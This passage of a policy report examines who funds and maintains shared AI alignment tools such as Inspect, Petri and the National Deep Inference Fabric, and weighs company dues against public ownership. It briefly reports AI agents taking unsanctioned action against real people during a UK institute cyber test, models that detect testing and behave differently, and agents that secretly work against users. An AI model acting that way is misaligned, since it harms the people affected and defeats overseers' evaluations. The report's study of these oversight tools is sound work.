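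The other forecasts are even rougher. The $350 million forecast for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, assumes that it will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants by the time of the estimate, and its wealth comes largely from its stake in OpenAI. If AI companies lose value, donors like the foundation will have less to give at the same time as the companies may be cutting costs.

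None of these totals shows how much goes to maintaining shared tools, but a full team for Inspect Evals would have cost about 0.3% of what Coefficient gave for technical AI safety in 2025.

### What is scarcest

A library used by government institutes and leading testing groups had to appeal for $50,000, which is surprising if funders have so much money. Coefficient Giving says that funding still falls well short of the good opportunities across its causes, but that its grantmakers' time is also scarce. While recruiting in the spring, it said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant leaving millions of dollars unspent for another year. Its staff also said that some grantees who could use more money were waiting because nobody had time to review them.

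This shortage of time is especially bad for small facilities. Coefficient expected a new grantmaker to give away at least $30 million in the first year. That would take about 61 grants of $490,000, more than one a week. A grantmaker can meet the target more easily with a few large grants. A facility that needs half a million dollars a year also has to go through a new review every year.

It seems even harder to find an organisation that will accept long-term responsibility for a tool. Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, two AI safety researchers who were giving away other people's money through Manifund, contributed $10,000 and $20,000 to Inspect Evals. Both thought a larger funder should take it on, but neither could make one do so. Hobbhahn suggested that such a funder give hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

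By November 2026, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, had taken over the code and maintenance of Inspect Evals, but it is unclear how many of the staff moved or who was paying. Generality Labs now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. This saves its engineers from reviewing poor submissions but limits how much of the upkeep volunteers can do.

Future Matters took over two of its coordination groups from other organisations, which thought the groups were necessary but could not keep running them. These are only a few cases, and organisations might be more willing to own such projects if someone promised them several years of funding. Paying $490,000 a year for five years would take about $2.2 million today at a 4% return, by the earlier formula for a fixed-term fund. Funders could easily afford this, but someone would have to take the time to choose the owner, agree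 on what it must maintain and decide what happens in the sixth year.

### From Anthropic to Meridian Labs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a free testing tool called Petri in October 2025. In a Petri test, an auditor model acts out a scenario with the model being tested. A judge model then scores the transcript for bad behaviour, such as deception or helping with a harmful request. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute uses it to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

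Anthropic controlled Petri, a tool for testing its competitors' AI models as well as its own. In May 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes tools for testing AI (Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

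Meridian Labs moved Petri's code to a new repository. Anyone could already copy the code, so the more important change is that Meridian Labs now decides what goes into the official version and has to fix it when it breaks. Anthropic announced no transfer of staff or money.

Anthropic compared Petri's handoff to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. The Linux Foundation collects fees from companies to support its projects, as it does for Jupyter, but Anthropic did not mention any similar income for Petri.

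Meridian Labs was a natural choice on technical grounds. JJ Allaire, one of its founders, created Inspect, the software Petri runs on. He developed it during a sabbatical at UK AISI (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). He had earlier founded Posit, a member of the Jupyter Foundation. Meridian Labs also maintains several of Inspect's add-ons, and UK AISI maintains others.

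Having so many related tools in one place makes it easier to keep them working together, but also makes them depend on the same few people. PyPI, the main index of Python software, lists Inspect, Inspect Evals and two Petri add-ons under Allaire's account, although others may be able to publish them too.

It is unclear who funds Meridian Labs. Anthropic's announcement does not name a funder. The nonprofit is also easy to confuse with others that have similar names. A 2024 grant of about $957,000 over three years went to a different Meridian, a shared workspace in Cambridge, England (Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs*). The Meridian Institute, which managed a fund for AI safety research, is also a separate organization.

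Who funds Meridian Labs matters for Petri's neutrality. If most of the money comes from Anthropic or its employees, Petri has a new manager but still depends on the same company. If it comes from a foundation, Petri is more independent of the companies whose models it tests, but the foundation may want to stop paying in a few years. Meridian Labs could settle the question by publishing its main funders and how long each has promised to support it.

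### From the Meridian Institute to the Frontier Model Forum

Unlike Petri, which moved away from the AI industry, the AI Safety Fund moved towards it. The fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million for research from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from private donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the Meridian Institute managed the money. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* described this management as independent.

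In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum began managing the fund itself. The Forum became responsible for the unspent money and for choosing new projects. The fund had no software to hand over, and the Forum has not mentioned taking on any of the institute's staff.

That December, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 organisations that had received more than $5 million in total. One was Apollo Research, which was building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users. The Forum said the winners came from more than 100 proposals. Applications had closed in January, months before the Meridian Institute announced it was shutting down, so these grants are little evidence of how the Forum would choose projects on its own.

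A researcher whose findings might embarrass Google or OpenAI now has to apply to an organisation that those companies helped found. Each company might welcome research that embarrasses a competitor, but they all have reason to avoid research that makes the whole industry look dangerous. Having an independent panel choose the projects and publish its reasons could reduce the risk of bias.

The fund is also a poor source of money for upkeep, because the Forum plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects" and has announced no new contributions. The private donors had helped pay for a fund with an outside manager, but less than two years later that manager was closing. A donor who cares about independence could prepare for this by naming a second outside manager in the original agreement or requiring the donors' consent before anyone takes over.

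### What makes these facilities different

Alignment tools go out of date quickly. Petri reached its third version within about seven months of its launch. One reason is that models can often detect when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. An add-on called Dish is meant to prevent detection by giving the model the same instructions and supporting software it would have in a real product.

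Tests also become too easy as models improve. In March, Coefficient Giving reported that METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete, was struggling to keep measuring this because models could do so many of its tasks. Tests rely on other people's software, so they can break even when nobody changes them. Some of Inspect Evals' tests stopped working when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, released a new version of one of its tools. Arcadia warned that such updates can also change a test's results without anyone noticing.

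An organization that takes over a tool from its founder therefore has to pay to keep redesigning it as well as to host it. A permanent endowment for a particular test makes little sense if the test may be useless in two years, but money for a framework like Inspect, which can run new tests as people write them, could stay useful for much longer. UK AISI quotes Apollo Research saying that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". Apollo dropped its own framework after a three-month trial.

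The richest users of alignment tools are often the companies that make the models being tested. Husain lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the maker of Grok among Inspect's users. Jupyter's supporters could ask companies to pay for software they relied on, with little concern that the companies would want it to produce favorable results. But a company that pays to maintain a safety test used on its own models has an interest in the score.

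Selling early access, as the Sloan survey did, could ruin a test. A company that saw the questions a year before everyone else could train its model on them, and a high score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Companies could safely buy faster technical help, or help running tests on their own systems.

Some research also needs access that only the company can give. An outsider can download an open model and examine its internal workings, but needs the company's cooperation to do this with a closed model such as Claude, or to see records of how the company trained it. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies, argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to private information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

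Companies can usually refuse to give outsiders access to their closed models. When AVERI launched in January, its founder, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, told Fortune that nobody was forcing companies to work with outside experts (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). A foundation can hand over a tool, its staff and its budget, but not this access. The successor has to negotiate it separately with each company, and may lose it after an unfavourable report.

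### The case for company dues

The companies are few and can easily afford to pay. If the Frontier Model Forum's four founding members split the cost of a full team for Inspect Evals, each would pay about $120,000 a year, less than a premier membership in the Jupyter Foundation. By Olson's reasoning, such a small group should be able to agree fairly easily, and even one member might benefit enough to cover the full cost alone.

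Pooling the money should also make testers less dependent on any one company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It cites the collapse of Enron, an American energy company, as a warning about what can happen when overseers depend financially on the firms they oversee. A tester that gets its income from one company may go easy on that company to keep the contract. If the money comes from a pool controlled by outsiders, the company can't punish the tester by withholding its fee.

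Anthropic seems to accept this argument. In September it said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The admission is believable because it weakens the case for Anthropic's own arrangement.

Philanthropy doesn't completely avoid the conflict of interest either. Transluce, a nonprofit that makes tools for examining AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The gifts were personal and unrestricted, and Transluce received nothing directly from AI companies. But employees may own shares in their company, so a Transluce report that damages the company could cost the donors money. Dues paid by the companies would at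 least make their role obvious.

### The case against

Pooled money still comes from the companies, which could all reduce their contributions if they disliked the testers' work. If dues were voluntary, any company could leave after a bad result. The AI Safety Fund also shows that an outside manager does not guarantee lasting outside control.

Many people already distrust the evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence. METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies, but critics point to its personal connections with them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.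 METR's spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. METR would probably face more suspicion if it accepted dues.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many supposedly independent evaluators share donors and former staff with the industry. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard for independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that this standard allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will invite them back. These are good reasons to expect bias, though they don't prove that anyone has changed a result. The concern about future access would apply even if all the money came from a neutral source.

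The danger depends partly on what the dues pay for. If a company pays someone to decide whether its model is safe, outsiders may be unable to check the decision because the evidence is private. If the company instead helps pay to maintain an open testing tool, other researchers can read the code and run the test on any model they can use. Companies could still influence which tests the maintainers improve, as member companies can influence Jupyter by choosing what their engineers work on.

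Benchmarks fall in between because their questions may have to stay secret. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists paid work for OpenAI on developing FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and auditing its data. This may have been the quickest way to pay for hard new questions, but OpenAI's models are tested on the same benchmark, so other people need to know which questions the company has seen.

Dues for open tools therefore seem reasonable if the companies commit for several years and have no vote on which tests to maintain. The companies may not agree to those terms, since influence is one of the few benefits they can get from paying for a free tool. A law could make them pay, but the main new American requirement is for audits, not funding. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to commission outside audits of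 their compliance. The auditors will probably use shared tools, and each will have an incentive to let someone else pay for the upkeep.

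## Public bodies as successors for alignment infrastructure

A government could pay for the tools that AI companies and their auditors share, without charging any company dues. The most likely candidates are the UK's AI Security Institute, its much smaller American counterpart, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). None of them seems to have taken over an alignment tool that a foundation started yet, so the best guide to how they would manage one is how they have maintained their own tools.

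| | UK AI Security Institute | US center for AI standards | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department | Part of a federal agency, with a bill pending to write it into law | Agency created by law |
| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $90 million), with another £120 million announced | Up to $10 million | About $2.25 million for access to model internals and $7 million to run a national computing programme |
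| Remit | Testing models, advising government, research on alignment and control | Testing models and setting standards | Most fields of science |
| Tools for outsiders | Inspect since 2024, and several more since | Has reportedly adopted an outside data format | Pays universities to run them |
| Time from call to award | Under six months | – | Twelve months |

### The UK institute and Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could presumably rename, merge or close it without changing any law. It has more than 100 technical staff and reports priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion.

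The AI Security Institute released its testing framework, Inspect, in April 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. It has kept adding related tools. In October 2025 it introduced ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave. Transect, which helps people follow what an AI agent did during a long test, came out a year later.

The institute has its own reason to keep Inspect working, because its staff use it to test models. The institute therefore fits Olson's account of a large user that will pay for a shared good on its own.

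The institute launched Inspect Evals in November 2024, but within a year Arcadia Impact, which maintained it, was asking small donors for money. A full team would have cost about 0.5% of the institute's budget, so the shortage probably reflected the institute's priorities more than a lack of money. A public body seems likely to maintain a tool its own staff need every day, but may neglect one that mostly helps other people.

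The government started both tools, and nonprofits later took on some of the upkeep. Philanthropists also pay for work that public bodies need. Founders Pledge directed $700,000 to two nonprofits, FAR.AI and Apart Research, to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The tests were for the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's AI law. Founders Pledge argued that the British, American and European bodies all need outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates", though it was explaining its own grants and so had reason to stress the need. Even so, a foundation that hands a tool to one of these bodies may still end up paying for its upkeep.

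The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme that outside partners help fund. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to these 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000. A foundation that is short of grantmakers could save time by contributing to a programme like this, because the institute organises the competition. But the grants are for research projects, so a team that uses one to build a useful tool may still have to find money to maintain the tool afterwards.

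### Whether British support will last

In 2025 the UK and US governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. The UK institute has kept supporting alignment research, even though the new name looked like a bad sign. It released ControlArena and awarded the Alignment Project's grants after the change, and it still lists alignment and control among its research areas.

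Its leaders have changed too. Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as interim director. By 30 November 2026 the institute had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

In mid-2026 Founders Pledge warned that political support for the UK's safety work had weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and publicity to defend that work. The institute later disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests.

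The government responded on 24 October, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The day before, the institute had published an investigation into why one of the models had misbehaved. If the money covers four years, it will raise the yearly budget by about 45%. Founders Pledge may have been too pessimistic, or campaigning may have helped, but British support looked stronger at the end of 2026 than it had in the summer. The Treasury said the money would pay for testing, research and technical standards, which need not include maintaining tools for outsiders.

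### The American center

The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The center began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name follows an executive order. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), the order directs the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

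New names do little harm by themselves, but the center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director of the center (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the center still had no permanent director.

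The center has stopped publishing its research as well. It produced a joint assessment of the AI model Kimi K3 with the UK institute in July, but in August Congress began asking why its reports had stopped. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two anonymous former officials who said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the center might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

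The center could use the money. It gets about an eighth as much funding as its British counterpart, and a full team for Inspect Evals would take nearly 5% of the center's budget. Its duties are also growing. In June, President Trump ordered the government to test leading models for cyber capabilities before their release.

Despite the center's recent history, it has some support in Congress. A House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill to write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. An authorisation provides no money, so even if the bill passes, the center could end up like the ocean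 database, which governments adopted without a budget.

Founders Pledge, which funds the EvalEval Coalition, says in one sentence that the center has adopted the coalition's common format for recording test results, but doesn't explain how the center uses it. If this is right, outside researchers built something that a government found useful, and a foundation is paying for the public dashboard. However, the center isn't publishing any results, so it can't help people compare them.

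### The National Deep Inference Fabric

NSF usually pays a university to run a facility, so a tool's staff would not have to become civil servants. NSF's main contribution to alignment research is the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University leads.

Researchers who want to know why a model gave a certain answer need to look at, and sometimes change, the calculations inside it. They can do this with a small model on their own computers, but few universities can afford to run the largest open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps shared copies of these models on a cluster of machines. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop and sends it to the cluster, which runs it and returns the results. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* puts the National Science Foundation (NSF) grant at $9 million.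 The grant also pays for free software and a national training programme.

The grant began on 1 May 2024 and runs for four years. NSF has funded it in stages, committing $1.6 million at first and a total of $6.2 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The award kept growing during a year when the administration was proposing deep cuts to NSF.

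It ends on 30 April 2028, less than 17 months from now. By the MacArthur Foundation's standard of two to three years for an exit, the search for a successor should already have begun, but no one has announced one.

NSF could make another award, but it does not always do so. It did not renew funding for AI2ES, an institute involving seven universities. Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications, reported that the institute had one year to spend its remaining money and would then effectively cease to exist. NSF said that further awards were possible if Congress provided the money. A similar one-year extension would keep the fabric open until April 2029, if it had saved enough to pay its staff.

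NSF's programme for data systems also offers "Transition to National-Scale Operations" awards. NSF has used them for a web platform, led by the University of California, Los Angeles, that connects researchers to computers and data. This is a promising precedent, although a service for examining AI models might not qualify for these awards.

A foundation could take over instead, though it would be unusual for private money to follow public money. The grant averages $2.25 million a year. A fund of about $10 million, earning 4% a year, would replace it for five years. That amount is about 6% of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. The cost may be higher, because the fabric relies on DeltaAI, an NSF-supported cluster at the University of Illinois, and a new funder might have to pay for computing that the grant does not cover.

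If nobody pays for the fabric, its software will still be usable, because it is free and also runs on researchers' own machines. People who study small models could therefore carry on. Researchers who study models too large for their own computers need the service most, and they would lose it.

### The national computing programme

The fabric already uses the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led programme that gives American researchers free access to computers, data and AI models. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 with help from other federal agencies and private companies. By September 2026 it had served about 900 research teams and educators.

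That month NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations center with colleagues in Texas. Part of the center's job, according to NSF, is to move suitable parts of the pilot into permanent infrastructure. A House committee had voted 29–0 in June in favor of writing NAIRR into law.

The operations center could help researchers find and use the fabric, which would fit NAIRR's goal of advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust" (Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). But someone else would have to pay for the fabric's machines. The $35 million is for management and coordination, and it can't be spent on research or on acquiring infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

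Alignment researchers also have to compete with other fields for computing time on NAIRR. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects. Three are on farm pests, cervical cancer treatment and untying knots. The other two are the National Deep Inference Fabric and a study of whether attackers can make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. This breadth does make the programme harder for a new government to dismiss as someone's pet cause.

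### How quickly public money arrives

| Programme | First call | Awards announced |
|---|---|---|
| UK grants for systemic AI safety | 15 October 2024 | 3 April 2025 |
| NAIRR operations center | 2 September 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
| AI Forge | 1 June 2026 | None found by late November 2026 |

The UK institute took less than six months to choose 20 projects that could each receive up to £200,000, while NSF took a year to choose one much larger project. NSF gave applicants five months of that year to write their proposals, which were due on 4 February 2026 (NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025)), and then took about seven months to decide.

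Private funders are not always faster than public ones. The AI Safety Fund took about 11 months from closing applications to announcing its grantees. A change of manager may have delayed it, and some applicants may have heard earlier, but the public bodies do not look especially slow by comparison. A wait of several months is also far shorter than the more than 20 years that the Thirty Meter Telescope's founders have waited. Alignment tools are small enough for an agency to fund from an existing programme, without asking Congress for a special appropriation.

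But a few months can be too long for a small team to wait. If a decision had taken a year, Arcadia's staff would have had to find other jobs.

The newest programme is AI Forge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in June with NSF and the American center. It will fund university research on understanding AI models, controlling them and protecting them from attack (DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026)). These are central subjects in alignment research, and DARPA (2026) gave much the same reason for funding them that a foundation might: problems with no immediate commercial payoff are "underfunded and under-explored" because they are not companies' main focus.

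DARPA planned to start a forum that summer, administered by a nonprofit, in which universities, companies and officials would choose the projects. It received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. By late November the programme's portal, run by GovSignals, had a second set of research challenges and instructions for applying, but listed no awards. Six months is not long for a new federal programme, but the tools researchers use can change in that time.

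Even when the money arrives, it will suit upkeep poorly. DARPA expects to give projects $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to one year. The smallest grant would pay for a full Inspect Evals team for about 18 months, but the project would have to end after 12. Only American universities could respond to the request for information, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, so Meridian Labs and Generality Labs could not respond in their own names. DARPA would prefer projects to release their results under open licences. The programme could therefore create several useful tools a year that would each soon need another funder.

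Depending on American science funding is also risky now. The White House's science adviser told Congress in July that total federal research spending would fall in 2027, even as the government pledged $5 billion for AI in research (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Projects presented as AI research may be safer than most while enthusiasm for AI lasts.

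Public bodies that could take over alignment infrastructure therefore do exist, and they are not very slow by the standards of research funding. The bigger difficulty is that they, like foundations, give most of their money as grants with an end date.

### Arguments for public ownership

The strongest argument for a public owner is probably legitimacy. A test can affect whether people trust a model, and eventually whether a company may sell it. Voters can remove a government whose judgement they dislike, but they have no such power over a foundation or an AI company. A public owner also doesn't need the companies' money to keep a test running.

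Governments also want things from AI companies. The Treasury's October package included a new laboratory to protect against biological threats, which will get up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is three times the yearly budget of the AI Security Institute, which tests both companies' models. The free access goes to the laboratory rather than the institute, and there is no sign that it has affected any test result. Still, a damaging report on either company's models would make a minister's dealings with that company awkward.

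Governments also have more money than this work needs. The UK institute could pay for Inspect, Inspect Evals and a service like the fabric with a few per cent of its budget. The American center could not do the same, at least on $10 million a year, so this advantage depends heavily on which government takes over.

Public bodies can offer their staff security clearance, which foundations can't buy. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require secret information, and publishing the test questions could be dangerous. The UK institute recruits from the intelligence services and gets access to leading models before their release, and a private successor would struggle to arrange either. But AI companies give that access voluntarily, so the institute could lose it, just as a nonprofit could.

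### Mandates, secrecy and hiring rules

A public body's priorities can change with an election or a new minister, and a foundation's can change with a new president. But a foundation can sign a five-year grant agreement that binds later presidents, while a government can revise a department's budget whenever it reviews spending. The UK institute says it has "long-term resourcing commitments", which is some reassurance. Contracts also help, and NSF's agreement with Northeastern has so far protected the fabric better than being inside NIST has protected the American center.

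Secrecy is harder to fix. A government may have good reasons to hide results about weapons, but it can use the same reasons to hide results that are merely embarrassing. Secrecy does less damage to open software. If a government stopped publishing its changes to Inspect, outsiders could continue from the last open version, though they would need new maintainers and the two versions would gradually become incompatible. Outsiders could not do this with a secret set of test questions, because they would have nothing to copy.

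Public bodies may also be unable to hire the staff they need. The House bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the American center can employ. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too. UNESCO's hiring freeze left the ocean database with a funded job it could not fill, and a software team inside a ministry could face the same problem.

Governments can recruit engineers. The UK institute, which describes itself as a startup inside government, has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government that can't do this could own a tool and pay a nonprofit to maintain it, as the UK institute did with Arcadia, but the contract has to fund the staff who do the maintenance.
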